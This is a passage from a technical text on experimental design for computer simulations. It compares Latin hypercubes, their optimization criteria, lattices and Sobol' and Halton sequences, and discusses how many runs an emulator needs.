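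| Three | 3.1 ± 1.6 | 3.1 ± 1.8 |

The pattern follows from Stein's formula. When failure depends on three inputs in this way, main effects account for only one seventh of the variance in whether a run fails, so Latin hypercube sampling leaves the other six sevenths. *Space-filling Design* calls a condition on single inputs "a crude way to spread things out" and notes that it helps less as the number of inputs grows.

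Exploratory ensembles are meant to reveal the kind of failure that needs three bad conditions, as in the Inland Empire study. The chance that none of 200 runs lands in the three-input failure region is about 4% with random draws and still about 3% with a Latin hypercube.

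## Improving and checking a Latin hypercube

To avoid diagonals and accidental correlations, analysts can look through many Latin hypercubes and keep a good one, since making a design takes almost no computing time compared with running most models. They need a score to rank the designs and an efficient way to search. Statisticians have proposed many scores, and a design that does well on one may do badly on another.

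### Distances between runs

The maximin criterion scores a design by the distance between its two closest runs,

d_min = min over all pairs of runs i, l of √[Σⱼ (xᵢⱼ − xₗⱼ)²],

and a larger value is better. Two runs that nearly coincide usually give nearly the same outcome, so one of them is wasted.

Take two designs with four runs and two inputs, each run in the middle of its slice. With slices numbered from 0 to 3, the runs are:

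- Design A: (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3)
- Design B: (0, 1), (1, 3), (2, 0), (3, 2)

In design A, the closest runs differ by one slice on each input, so they are √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 slices apart, or 0.354 of the side of the square. In design B, four of the six pairs differ by one slice on one input and two on the other, so they are √(1² + 2²) = 2.24 slices apart, or 0.559 of the side. The other two pairs are farther apart, so B has the larger minimum distance and is the better design by this measure.

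Lin and Tang show that maximin designs tend to place runs near the boundary when they are not restricted to Latin hypercubes. The best four-run maximin design in a square puts one run in each corner, so each input takes only two values. In 1995 Max Morris and Toby Mitchell proposed searching for the best maximin design only among Latin hypercubes, which prevents an input from repeating a value.

The minimax criterion measures holes instead. It takes the spot in the cube that is farthest from any run and scores the design by that spot's distance to its nearest run,

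h = max over all x in the cube of (min over i of ‖x − xᵢ‖),

so smaller is better. In design A the worst spots are the two empty corners, 0.729 from the nearest run. In design B no spot is more than 0.395 away.

This is closer to what an exploratory analyst wants to know. It also matters for emulators, which are fast statistical approximations of a model, fitted to its existing runs. *Design of Experiments for Emulations* reviews theorems showing that the largest possible error of a common type of emulator shrinks as h does. If the emulator is built on the assumption that the outcome is smoother than it really is, the error bound also grows with the ratio of h to d_min, so the runs should be well separated too.

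Finding h requires searching the whole cube, and Damblin and colleagues report that even the better methods work poorly with more than four or five inputs. Most analysts therefore use maximin, although a large d_min does not guarantee small holes.

Maximin has a practical weakness as well. Its score depends only on the closest pair, so most small changes to a design leave it the same. Morris and Mitchell replaced it with a sum over all pairs,

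φ_q = [Σ 1/dᵢₗ^q]^(1/q),

where dᵢₗ is the distance between runs i and l, and smaller is better. A large q makes the closest pairs dominate. Lin and Tang give values from 5 for small designs to 50 for large ones. When Damblin and colleagues optimized designs of 100 runs and ten inputs, minimizing φ_q produced a larger d_min than maximizing d_min directly.

Neither score accounts for how the runs are spread when only a few inputs matter. Two runs can be far apart in ten dimensions and still have nearly the same values for the two inputs that drive the outcome.

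### Discrepancy

Discrepancy compares the share of runs inside a box with the box's volume. The best-known version, star discrepancy, takes the worst box and is hard to compute. The L2 versions average the squared differences over many boxes and have exact formulas. The centered version uses boxes that reach from a point to the nearest corner of the cube:

CD² = (13/12)^k − (2/n) Σᵢ Πⱼ (1 + ½|xᵢⱼ − ½| − ½|xᵢⱼ − ½|²) + (1/n²) Σᵢ Σₗ Πⱼ (1 + ½|xᵢⱼ − ½| + ½|xₗⱼ − ½| − ½|xᵢⱼ − xₗⱼ|).

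The wrap-around version uses boxes that can leave the cube on one side and re-enter on the opposite side:

WD² = −(4/3)^k + (1/n²) Σᵢ Σₗ Πⱼ [3/2 − |xᵢⱼ − xₗⱼ|(1 − |xᵢⱼ − xₗⱼ|)].

Here i and l each index all n runs, including i = l, and j indexes the k inputs. Smaller values are better for both versions. Both include boxes in every subset of the inputs, so a design that looks clumped on two inputs gets a worse score even if it fills the full cube well.

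Wrap-around discrepancy can fail to distinguish small designs. For the two four-run designs, centered discrepancy differs clearly, at 0.155 for A and 0.128 for B, but wrap-around discrepancy is nearly the same, at 0.192 and 0.189. Wrapping the square makes all four corners the same point, so a run near one corner also counts as near the two empty corners. With many runs, wrap-around discrepancy does detect a diagonal pattern.

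### Correlations and orthogonal arrays

A simpler check is the correlation between each pair of input columns. Designers usually report the largest or the average absolute correlation. In a random Latin hypercube with n runs, the typical size of a correlation is about 1/√(n − 1). With 200 runs that is 0.07, and if there are six inputs, the largest of the 15 absolute correlations is usually around 0.14.

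If every correlation is zero, the design is orthogonal, and a regression can estimate the linear effect of each input without mixing it up with the others. According to Lin and Tang, an orthogonal Latin hypercube with four or more runs and at least two inputs exists unless the number of runs is two more than a multiple of four, so exact orthogonality is possible with 200 runs but not with 50 or 250. This restriction rarely matters in practice, because a correlation of 0.01 does no harm.

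A design can have low correlation and still fill the space poorly. For example, 16 runs placed along the two diagonals of a square can use every slice once and have a correlation of exactly zero, but they leave a large triangle empty along each side.

In 1993 Boxin Tang found a way to guarantee that every pair of inputs fills its square. He started from an orthogonal array, a table in which any two columns contain every combination of levels equally often. The example that Lin and Tang print has nine runs, four inputs and three levels. For each input, the three runs at level 1 receive slices 0 to 2 in random order, those at level 2 receive slices 3 to 5, and those at level 3 receive slices 6 to 8:

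| Run | Levels in the array | Slices in the Latin hypercube |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 0, 2 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 0, 4, 5, 6 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 3, 2 | 1, 8, 6, 5 |
| 4 | 2, 1, 2, 2 | 3, 0, 3, 3 |
| 5 | 2, 2, 3, 1 | 5, 3, 8, 1 |
| 6 | 2, 3, 1, 3 | 4, 6, 1, 8 |
| 7 | 3, 1, 3, 3 | 7, 1, 7, 7 |
| 8 | 3, 2, 1, 2 | 6, 5, 2, 4 |
| 9 | 3, 3, 2, 1 | 8, 7, 4, 0 |

If you plot any two of the four inputs and divide the square into a 3-by-3 grid, each box contains exactly one run. Tang's designs also make averages more precise, because they remove two-input interactions as well as main effects from the leading term of the variance. For the outcome x₁x₂, this removes the entire leading term.

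Tang's construction works only for certain numbers of runs. With one run per box, the number of runs is the square of the number of levels, and suitable arrays don't exist for every number of levels. An analyst who planned 200 runs on six inputs could use 169 instead, with 13 levels per input. The construction also places the runs at random within their boxes, so some can end up close together. *Musings on Constructions of Optimal Latin Hypercube Designs with Flexible Sizes* (Wang, Xiao and Mandal, 2020) describes a search that improves the distances between runs and keeps every box filled by swapping slices only between runs at the same level.

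### Maximum projection designs

Roshan Joseph, Evren Gul and Shan Ba proposed the maximum projection criterion, or MaxPro, in 2015 to spread runs out in every subset of the inputs at once. It uses the formula

ψ = {[2/(n(n − 1))] Σ 1/Πⱼ (xᵢⱼ − xₗⱼ)²}^(1/k),

where the sum covers every pair of runs and smaller is better. Ordinary distance adds up the squared gaps on the separate inputs, whereas MaxPro multiplies them, so one tiny gap is enough to spoil the score. Suppose two runs differ by 0.01 on one input and 0.9 on another. Their distance, 0.90, looks excellent, but they contribute 1/(0.01 × 0.9)², or about 12,300, to the sum. A pair that differs by 0.45 on both inputs is closer together, at 0.64, and contributes only 24.

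All the criteria prefer design B, though by very different margins:

| Score | Better when | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest distance, d_min | larger | 0.354 | 0.559 |
| Largest hole, h | smaller | 0.729 | 0.395 |
| φ_q with q = 5 | smaller | 3.54 | 2.40 |
| Centered discrepancy | smaller | 0.155 | 0.128 |
| Wrap-around discrepancy | smaller | 0.192 | 0.189 |
| Correlation | nearer 0 | 1 | 0 |
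| MaxPro, ψ | smaller | 11.6 | 7.2 |

MaxPro designs sample the cube unevenly on average, though this can't be seen from a single design. Vořechovský and Mašek (2026), in *Uniform maximum projection designs for computer experiments*, generated 10,000 optimized MaxPro Latin hypercubes for each of several sizes and counted how often a run landed in each cell of the cube. The designs placed too few runs in the corners and too many in a layer a little way in from the boundary, which biased averages over the runs. MaxPro designs did worse than random Latin hypercubes at estimating the mean of a test function that depended on only some of the inputs.

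Joseph and his coauthors knew that their designs were uneven but argued that this mattered little, because most computer experiments aim to approximate a function rather than average it. That argument is weaker for exploratory ensembles, because a plan that fails only when several inputs are extreme fails near a corner, where these designs have too few runs.

The remedy is to measure each gap on a wrapped range, replacing |xᵢⱼ − xₗⱼ| with the smaller of that gap and 1 minus that gap. Values of 0.05 and 0.95 are then 0.10 apart instead of 0.90. This removes the edges that the search could favor or avoid. In repeated trials, Vořechovský and Mašek found that the runs sampled all regions equally often and gave unbiased averages. This evenness holds across many designs, but any single design can still have a hole in an inconvenient place.

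### Searching by swapping

Even ten runs and three inputs allow about 13 trillion Latin hypercubes, so analysts search by making small changes. The standard method is simulated annealing, which Morris and Mitchell adapted to Latin hypercubes:

1. Draw a random Latin hypercube, compute its score and choose a starting "temperature" T.
2. Pick one input and two runs at random, and swap the two runs' slices for that input. Every slice still appears once, so the result is still a Latin hypercube.
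3. Compute the new score. If it is better, keep the swap. If it is worse, keep the swap anyway with probability exp[−(new score − old score)/T].
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, lowering T as the search goes on. Morris and Mitchell lower it only after a set number of swaps without improvement.
5. When the time runs out or the score stops improving, return the best design found along the way.

Accepting some bad swaps lets the search escape from designs that no single swap can improve. If a swap worsens the score by 0.1, the search accepts it 37% of the time when T is 0.1, but only about once in 22,000 tries when T is 0.01.

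Three swaps of the second input turn design A into design B:

| Swap | Second input's slices, runs 1 to 4 | d_min | φ_q with q = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.354 | 3.54 |
| Runs 1 and 3 | 2, 1, 0, 3 | 0.354 | 3.28 |
| Runs 1 and 2 | 1, 2, 0, 3 | 0.354 | 2.99 |
| Runs 2 and 4 | 1, 3, 0, 2 | 0.559 | 2.40 |

The smallest distance changes only at the last swap, so a search that used it alone would not have counted the first two swaps as improvements. φ_q improves with each swap because fewer pairs are at the minimum distance.

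The main alternative is the enhanced stochastic evolutionary algorithm, which Ruichen Jin, Wei Chen and Agus Sudjianto published in 2005. It makes the same kind of swap but tries several at a time, and it can raise the temperature as well as lower it, depending on how many swaps it has recently accepted. Damblin and colleagues found that it improved designs faster at first and finished at about the same quality. In their tests with 50 runs and five inputs, about 15,000 swaps usually brought the smallest distance above 0.5, but getting past 0.56 took 350,000.

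A swap changes only the distances between the two swapped runs and the others. With 200 runs, that is 396 of the 19,900 pairs, so a program can update the score instead of recalculating it. *Optimized and regularly repeated lattice-based Latin hypercube designs for large-scale computer experiments* (He, Gong and Li, 2025) points out that several popular R packages do not use this shortcut.

### How optimized designs compare

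Damblin and colleagues tested whether optimized designs still spread their points evenly when only two inputs matter. For each number of inputs they tried, from 2 to 54, they made five optimized Latin hypercubes of 100 runs and computed the discrepancy of every pair of inputs. In unoptimized Latin hypercubes, a pair's centered discrepancy was about 0.017.

Designs optimized for centered discrepancy beat that value even with 54 inputs, though their advantage shrank slowly as inputs were added. Designs optimized for wrap-around discrepancy also kept their advantage. Beyond about ten inputs, maximin designs covered any two inputs no more evenly than an unoptimized design did. Yet they ranked first on a measure of how well the runs filled the full space. The researchers recommended centered discrepancy as the best compromise. They stopped some searches early, which makes the comparison less exact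 but closer to what analysts do in practice.

*Design of Experiments for Emulations* makes a smaller comparison with ten runs and four inputs. The score averages the reciprocal of the distance between runs over all pairs of inputs, so lower is better. The maximin design scored 0.306, a MaxPro design 0.297, and two others 0.292. One of those two came from a search that optimized nearly the same score, so its result was expected. The other came from the uniform projection criterion, which instead averages the squared centered discrepancy over all pairs of inputs. The best and worst scores differ by only about 5%, but the maximin design also had a visible fault, with its runs falling along two lines on the first and fourth inputs.

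Differences of this size often have little effect on the final analysis. The same review fitted emulators to four test models with three to nine inputs, using 50 to 300 runs, and no type of design consistently gave the most accurate predictions. On a fifth model, of a robot arm, maximin designs gave the worst predictions with few runs, and Tang's orthogonal-array designs gave the worst with many. Avoiding bad designs seems to bring much more benefit than perfecting good ones.

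Computing time can therefore decide which criterion to use. A laptop needed about 20 minutes to produce the best of 100 designs with 200 runs and six inputs for maximin, 13 minutes for MaxPro and 48 seconds for uniform projection. For a first exploratory ensemble, centered discrepancy or uniform projection is a sensible default. If the analyst needs unbiased averages, a wrap-around criterion is safer, since He and colleagues note that designs optimized for ordinary distances or centered discrepancy are also uneven over repeated searches.

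### Lattices for large ensembles

Swapping works less well as the ensemble grows. In tests with 100 runs and four inputs, and with 1,000 runs and ten inputs, He and colleagues found that 100,000 swaps were not enough for the search to settle. Their solution was to consider only lattices, in which each run is the previous one shifted by a fixed step. Run i receives slice

(i·vⱼ + δⱼ) mod n

of input j, where vⱼ is a whole number that shares no factor with n, and δⱼ is a starting offset. With five runs, steps of 1 and 2 and no offset, the slices are (0, 0), (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 1) and (4, 3).

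The search now has to choose only one step per input. There are 40 distinct steps for 200 runs and 99 for 199 runs, because 199 is prime. The search settled after about 500 trials for the smaller of the two test designs and about 5,000 for the larger. With 100 or more runs, the optimized lattices outperformed the swapped designs in most comparisons, and they gave smaller errors in estimates of the average outcome of four test models.

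Lattices also tend to be good or bad on several criteria at once. Among 1,000 random Latin hypercubes with 100 runs and four inputs, the correlation between wrap-around discrepancy and a score based on smallest distance was 0.08, compared with 0.58 among random lattices. An analyst who optimizes an ordinary Latin hypercube for one criterion therefore can't assume the others have improved.

### Checking a finished design

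The checks below need no model runs. They use the 0-to-1 coordinates because distances in raw units depend on whether an input is in meters or kilometers. The design's scores can be compared with the same scores for about 1,000 random Latin hypercubes that have the same number of runs and inputs.

- Plot every pair of inputs and look for diagonals, bands, clumps and empty corners. Six inputs give 15 plots. With 54 inputs there are 1,431, so sort the pairs by discrepancy and look at the worst few. A lattice always shows parallel lines, which matter only if the gaps between them are wide.
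- Find the largest absolute correlation between two inputs. It should be well below the typical value for the random designs, which is about 0.14 for 200 runs and six inputs. Lin and Tang report a design with only 13 runs and 12 inputs in which no correlation exceeds 0.05, so this is not a demanding standard.
- Find the smallest distance between two runs, and compare it with the random designs. Repeat the check after rounding inputs to whole numbers or converting them to switches, because two different points in the cube can become the same model run.
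- Compute the centered discrepancy for all the inputs together and for each pair. For a pair of inputs in a random Latin hypercube, it is about 1/(6√n), which gives 0.017 for 100 runs and 0.012 for 200. Some programs report the square of the discrepancy, so use the same program for the finished design and the random ones.

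## Latin hypercubes or low-discrepancy sequences

A Latin hypercube spreads the values of each input evenly across its range, then combines them at random or by a search. Low-discrepancy sequences also control the combinations, using a fixed rule that converts each run's index into a point in the unit cube. The first n points fill the cube fairly evenly for any n. Mathematicians developed these sequences to estimate averages, a use called quasi-Monte Carlo, but the sequences also work as experimental designs.

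### Halton points

The van der Corput sequence, from 1935, fills the range of a single input. Point i is the binary digits of i, reversed and placed after the binary point. For example, 6 is 110 in binary, which becomes 0.011, or 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. In symbols, if i = a₀ + 2a₁ + 4a₂ + …, the point is a₀/2 + a₁/4 + a₂/8 + …. The last binary digit of i changes at every step and determines which half of the range the point falls in, so successive points alternate between the halves.

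In 1960 John Halton extended the idea to several inputs by giving each one its own prime base:

| i | In base 2 | First input | In base 3 | Second input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 10 | 1/4 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 11 | 3/4 | 10 | 1/9 |
| 4 | 100 | 1/8 | 11 | 4/9 |
| 5 | 101 | 5/8 | 12 | 7/9 |
| 6 | 110 | 3/8 | 20 | 2/9 |
| 7 | 111 | 7/8 | 21 | 5/9 |

The third input uses base 5, the fourth base 7, and so on. Large bases can leave inputs strongly correlated. The 19th and 20th inputs use bases 67 and 71, so for the first 67 points their values at point i are i/67 and i/71, which puts the points on a straight line. After 200 points the two inputs still have a correlation of about 0.64, compared with a typical 0.07 in a random Latin hypercube of that size. *Neural Low-Discrepancy Sequences* (Van Huffel, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) attributes Halton's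 poor results on a test function with eight inputs to such patterns. Randomly permuting the digits breaks up the lines.

### Sobol' points and scrambling

Ilya Sobol' published a sequence in 1967 that uses base 2 for every input. Each input has its own list of binary fractions v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on, called direction numbers, so that the inputs don't all take the same values. An input's value at point i is found by combining the direction numbers whose positions match the 1s in the binary form of i, counting from the right, using "exclusive or", which adds binary digits without carrying.

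The first input has direction numbers 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, which reproduce the van der Corput sequence. The second has 0.100, 0.110 and 0.101 in binary, or 1/2, 3/4 and 5/8. For i = 6, or 110, the rule combines v₂ and v₃. For the second input, 0.110 and 0.101 give 0.011, or 3/8. The first eight points on two inputs are

(0, 0), (1/2, 1/2), (1/4, 3/4), (3/4, 1/4), (1/8, 5/8), (5/8, 1/8), (3/8, 3/8), (7/8, 7/8).

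Each direction number for the second input is the previous one combined with a copy of itself shifted one place to the right, so 0.100 and 0.010 give 0.110. Later inputs use longer recurrences, which come from primitive polynomials (roughly the binary counterpart of prime numbers). The user chooses the first few direction numbers, so many Sobol' sequences exist (*A Scrambled Method of Moments*, 2019). Stephen Joe and Frances Kuo published a popular set of direction numbers that spreads points well across pairs of inputs.

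Sobol' points are balanced in boxes of many shapes. If the square for two inputs is divided into 16 equal boxes, as a 16-by-1, 8-by-2, 4-by-4, 2-by-8 or 1-by-16 grid, each box contains exactly one of the first 16 points. Owen (2020) counts 80 such boxes across the five grids in *On dropping the first Sobol' point*. A 16-point Latin hypercube guarantees this balance only for the 32 boxes in the 16-by-1 and 1-by-16 grids.

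More generally, a (t, m, k)-net is a set of 2ᵐ points on k inputs in which every box of this kind with volume 2^(t−m) contains exactly 2ᵗ points. A smaller t is better. For Sobol' points, the standard value is 0 with two inputs, 1 with three and 23 with ten. The net property therefore guarantees nothing about the full ten-dimensional cube until the design has more than 2²³, or 8.4 million, points, although small groups of inputs are balanced with far fewer.

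In 1995 Owen proposed scrambling the points. For each input, a coin flip determines whether to swap the two halves of the range. Separate flips then determine whether to swap the two quarters within each half, the eighths within each quarter, and so on. The points keep their balance, but each one is uniformly distributed over the cube, so the average outcome is unbiased. The analyst can also repeat the scramble independently several times and calculate an error bar from the resulting estimates.

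### A bound that fails with many inputs

Star discrepancy, the worst-box measure, uses only boxes that start at the origin. For a box with its far corner at c = (c₁, …, c_k),

D* = largest value over all c of |(runs in the box)/n − c₁c₂…c_k|.

Four runs at 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8 on one input have a star discrepancy of 1/8. The Koksma-Hlawka inequality turns this into a limit on the error of an average:

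|average over the runs − true average| ≤ V(f) · D*.

V(f) is the Hardy-Krause variation, which measures how much the outcome rises and falls. With one input, it is the integral of |f′(x)|. For y = x² it equals 1, so the error with these four runs is at most 0.125. The actual error is 0.005.

The bound becomes useless as the number of inputs grows. For a low-discrepancy sequence, D* is at most a constant times (ln n)ᵏ/n. With 10 inputs and 1,000 runs, (ln n)ᵏ/n is about 250,000, compared with 0.03 for 1/√n, the corresponding figure for random sampling. D* never exceeds 1, so a limit of 250,000 is uninformative. The expression grows with each added run until n reaches e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and falls below 1/√n only after about 10³⁹ runs. V(f) is also usually infinite when the outcome jumps from success to failure, unless the boundary between them runs parallel to the axes.

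### Effective dimension

Low-discrepancy sequences nevertheless often do well with dozens or hundreds of inputs. The usual explanation is that the model has a low effective dimension. Kucherenko, Albrecht and Saltelli (2015), in *Exploring multi-dimensional spaces*, use two definitions of effective dimension, both based on dividing the outcome's variance into parts due to single inputs, pairs, triples and so on.

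- In the truncation sense, it is the smallest number of leading inputs that together account for 99% of the variance.
- In the superposition sense, it is the smallest group size such that groups of that size or smaller account for 99% of the variance.

A sum of ten equally important inputs has a truncation dimension of 10, because every input matters, but a superposition dimension of 1, because the inputs don't interact. If the outcome of a ten-input model depends only on the product x₁x₂, both dimensions are 2.

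A Latin hypercube removes only the main effects from the leading term of the error, whereas Sobol' points can also balance pairs and small groups of inputs. In the earlier example of a plan that fails only when three inputs are all in their worst quarter, pairs of inputs account for three sevenths of the variance, and a Latin hypercube removes none of this. If the three inputs come first in a Sobol' design with 256 runs, and each worst quarter is at one end of its range, exactly four runs land in the failure region. A Latin hypercube of the same size puts 4 ± 1.8 runs there.

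The truncation dimension depends on the order of the inputs, and the early columns of a Sobol' sequence are usually the best balanced. Analysts should therefore assign those columns to the inputs they expect to matter most.

### Tests on known functions

Kucherenko and colleagues compared random sampling, ordinary Latin hypercubes and Sobol' points on functions whose true averages they could calculate. They sorted the functions into three types. Type A functions have a few dominant inputs. In types B and C, all inputs matter about equally, with weak interactions in B and strong ones in C. They repeated each estimate 50 times and fitted the error to n^(−α), where n is the number of runs. Halving the error takes four times as many runs when α = 0.5 and twice as many when α = 1.

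| Function | Inputs | Random, α | Latin hypercube, α | Sobol', α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 360 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| A, second | 100 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| B, first | 30 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| B, first | 100 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| B, second | 30 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| B, second | 100 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| C, first | 10 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| C, second | 10 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.68 |

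Sobol' points converged fastest in every case, including the 360-input function. Latin hypercubes clearly improved on random sampling only for type B, where they could also match or beat Sobol' points in small samples. With 30 inputs, Sobol' points had the smaller error only above about 1,000 runs, which is more than many exploratory ensembles contain.

The researchers called Sobol' points the safer choice for a model of unknown type, since most models have a few important inputs and many minor ones. They did not test optimized Latin hypercubes, which were too slow to construct at the sizes they used (up to about a million points). They expected the advantage on type C to shrink as the number of inputs grew.

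Roy (2026), in *LAT*, repeated the comparison with other run counts. The table gives the typical error in the estimated average, in units of 0.00001:

| Function | Random, 1,000 runs | Latin hypercube, 1,000 | Halton, 1,000 | Sobol', 1,000 | Sobol', 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A, 5 inputs | 1,300 | 330 | 50 | 54 | 17 |
| Type B, 5 inputs | 470 | 36 | 27 | 7.4 | 0.94 |
| Sum of 5 separate effects | 3,400 | 3.7 | 220 | 41 | 4.6 |
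| Pure interaction of 3 inputs | 400 | 390 | 72 | 54 | 16 |

As expected from Stein's formula, the Latin hypercube did very well on the sum and poorly on the pure interaction. On a standard model of water flow through a borehole, with eight inputs, 1,000 Latin hypercube runs cut the variance of the average by a factor of 31 relative to random sampling, and 1,024 Sobol' runs cut it by a factor of about 41,000. On a model of a robot arm, also with eight inputs, the Sobol' factor was only 2.5, because the outcome depends jointly on all the inputs.

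Most of these functions are smooth, but the outcome jumps when a plan either fails or succeeds. For a function that jumped across a slanted boundary, Sobol' points lost most of their advantage. Roy's own design, which cuts the cube into n boxes of equal volume and puts one run in each, had at most 1.35 times the error of Sobol' points. With 30 inputs, the differences between methods also became small on most functions. The large gains in estimating averages of smooth functions are therefore a poor guide to how well a design will locate failures.

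### Handling Sobol' points correctly

Sobol' points work best when the number of runs is a power of two. Using 1,000 points instead of 1,024 multiplied the errors in the table above by three to nine, because removing 24 points leaves the set unbalanced. Owen warns that 1,000 points may do worse than 512. For the sum of five separate effects, the error at powers of two falls roughly as n^(−3/2), so 512 points should give an error of about 13 units, a third of the error with 1,000.

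Many programs used to skip the first Sobol' point because it lies at the origin, where every input is at its minimum. If the analyst converts the inputs to normal distributions, those minimums become minus infinity. But skipping the point makes the sample less balanced. In the 16-point example, replacing (0, 0) with the 17th point, (1/32, 17/32), leaves one of the 4-by-4 boxes empty and puts two points in another.

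The replacement changes the estimated average by

[f(new point) − f(first point)]/n.

The error from dropping the first point of a low-discrepancy sequence shrinks only as 1/n, while the error of a scrambled design on a smooth function can shrink almost as fast as n^(−3/2). These rates differ by a factor of √n, so with 1,024 runs, dropping the point can make the error roughly 32 times larger. In Owen's test on a ten-input formula for the weight of an airplane wing, dropping it slowed convergence to about 1/n. Scrambling makes dropping the point unnecessary because it moves the point off the origin. If the number of runs is a fixed power of two, the analyst can instead add 1/(2n) to every coordinate.

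Taking every second point is even worse. The van der Corput sequence alternates between the lower and upper halves of the range, so one half gets no runs.

The analyst should also plot pairs of late inputs, even after scrambling. Owen notes that Sobol' points often form blocks with twice the normal density next to empty ones. Scrambling moves these blocks but does not fill the empty ones. Garud, Karimi and Kraft (2017) found in *Design of Computer Experiments* that Sobol' points with Joe and Kuo's direction numbers did very well with many inputs, while Halton points suited problems with few.

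These precautions matter less when the analyst is looking for regions where a plan fails. One missing point leaves only a small gap in a map of those regions, though it would cause a serious error in a very precise average.

### Lattices that keep runs apart

A design can spread its runs evenly across boxes and still place some of them close together. As the number of runs n grows, the closest pairs of Sobol' or Halton points approach each other faster than necessary, which can make an emulator's calculations unstable. A quasi-uniform family of designs avoids this by keeping the ratio of the largest hole to the smallest distance between runs below a fixed limit for all n.

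Mathematicians knew that lattices with this property existed for any number of inputs, but they had no explicit way to construct them for three or more. *Space-Filling Lattice Designs for Computer Experiments* (Sakai and Goda, 2026) provides two. As in the lattices described earlier, each run is the previous one shifted by a fixed step.

The first recipe takes the steps from roots of 2. For two inputs, it multiplies 2^(1/3) and 2^(2/3) by a run count n for which both products are unusually close to whole numbers. With n = 177, the products are 223.006 and 280.970, which round to 223 and 281. Subtracting 177 leaves steps of 46 and 104, so run i sits at the fractional parts of 46i/177 and 104i/177. However, few run counts qualify. The next one after 177 is 681, and with five inputs, no run count between 138 and 531 qualifies.

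The second recipe works for any prime number of runs, n. It tests every whole number a below n, using steps of 1, a, a² and so on (keeping only remainders after division by n), and selects the a that gives the best-spaced lattice. For 251 runs and five inputs, the search gave a = 124, with steps of 1, 124, 65, 28 and 209. Every such design is also a Latin hypercube.

In emulator tests with two inputs and more than 100 runs, both kinds of lattice gave smaller errors than Sobol', Halton or random points. The gain was smaller with three inputs, and there was no clear gain with five or seven. The first recipe also produced a bad design with 138 runs and five inputs, in which the second and fifth inputs had only 23 distinct pairs of values, each appearing six times.

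### Learned and optimized points

Researchers have also begun to construct points with machine learning. *Message-Passing Monte Carlo* (2024) introduced a neural network that moves random points until their discrepancy is very low. The network must be retrained for each new number of points.

Van Huffel and colleagues trained a neural network to generate a low-discrepancy sequence by mapping each run's number to a point. They trained it first to imitate Sobol' points, then to lower the discrepancy of every initial segment at once. Without the imitation stage, the points collapsed toward a corner of the cube. With four inputs and up to 10,000 points, the learned sequence had lower discrepancy than Sobol' and Halton at every length reported.

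On the borehole model, the network's points beat Sobol' points at 9 of 13 run counts between 20 and 500. With 500 runs, their error was 0.065, compared with 0.112 for Sobol' and 0.262 for Halton. But the network's training gave more weight to inputs that a sensitivity analysis had found important, which an analyst cannot know before the first runs. The comparison also put the Sobol' points at a disadvantage, because they were unscrambled and none of the run counts was a power of two.

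Other researchers optimize points without a neural network:

- *Low-Discrepancy Set Post-Processing via Gradient Descent* (2025) describes small adjustments that cut the discrepancy of 260 Sobol' points on two inputs by about a third.
- *Optimizing Kernel Discrepancies via Subset Selection* (2025) picks the best subset of a larger set of points, and gets lower star discrepancy than Sobol' sets of the same size on three inputs.
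- Ait Abderrahim, Doerr and Durand (2026), in *Generating Point Sets of Low Star Discrepancy by Optimizing Kronecker Constructions*, search for the best step sizes in a lattice-like design. With three inputs and 200 points, their star discrepancy was 0.025, compared with 0.037 for Sobol' points. With four inputs they found no improvement on the best existing sets.

Most of these gains are improvements in discrepancy with two to four inputs, rather than in finding regions. An analyst with six or more inputs has little reason yet to replace Sobol' points or an optimized Latin hypercube with these methods.

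### Choosing between them

The choice depends mainly on what the runs are for and whether their number is fixed.

| Situation | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| Estimating averages of a smooth outcome | Several scrambles of a Sobol' design, each with a power of two runs |
| Estimating averages when effects nearly add up, or the run count is awkward | Latin hypercube |
| Adding runs later | Scrambled Sobol' sequence, ideally doubling the total each time |
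| Fitting an emulator with two or three inputs | Quasi-uniform lattice |
| Fitting an emulator with more inputs | Optimized Latin hypercube or scrambled Sobol' design |
| Finding regions with at least 2ᵏ runs for k inputs | Scrambled Sobol' design |
| Finding regions with fewer runs | Optimized Latin hypercube |

Kucherenko and colleagues describe the property behind the 2ᵏ rule. With suitable direction numbers, each successive block of 2ᵏ Sobol' points contains exactly one point for every combination of low and high halves of the k inputs. Six inputs have 64 such combinations, so an analyst who can make at most 200 runs could make 192 and get three points for each combination. To estimate an average, 128 or 256 runs would be a better choice.

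Ten inputs at two levels each have 1,024 combinations, so any 200-run design leaves most of them empty. An optimized Latin hypercube at least spreads the runs evenly over each pair of inputs. With 30 or more inputs, assigning the important ones to the right columns of the design, or screening out the inert ones, will probably help more than switching to a different family of designs.

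## Deciding how many runs to make and how to add more

The number of runs an ensemble needs depends on what the analyst will use it for. A few dozen runs can be enough to fit an emulator, while finding a small region where a plan fails can take thousands.

### Runs for an emulator

The usual rule is ten runs per input. Loeppky, Sacks and Welch (2009), in *Choosing the Sample Size of a Computer Experiment*, tested it on Gaussian process emulators, a common type that assumes the outcomes of two runs, i and l, have the correlation

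exp[−Σⱼ θⱼ(xᵢⱼ − xₗⱼ)²],

where a larger θⱼ means that the outcome changes faster with input j. To measure the error, the researchers left out one run at a time and predicted it from the others. They considered an emulator useful if its typical error was below 10% of the range of outcomes. On a model of cell signaling in yeast with four inputs, 40 runs gave an error of 2.8%, and 80 runs roughly halved it.

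They then generated artificial outcomes with 5 to 20 inputs. The difficulty depended mainly on the total sensitivity, τ = θ₁ + … + θ_k, and much less on the number of inputs. Ten runs per input gave errors of about 10% or less when τ was at most 10. When τ was 20 or more, the rule worked only if a few inputs accounted for most of the sensitivity. The error fell roughly as n^(−c), so halving it takes 2^(1/c) times as many runs. With ten inputs, the results were:

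| Total sensitivity, τ | c | Runs needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.97 | 2 times as many |
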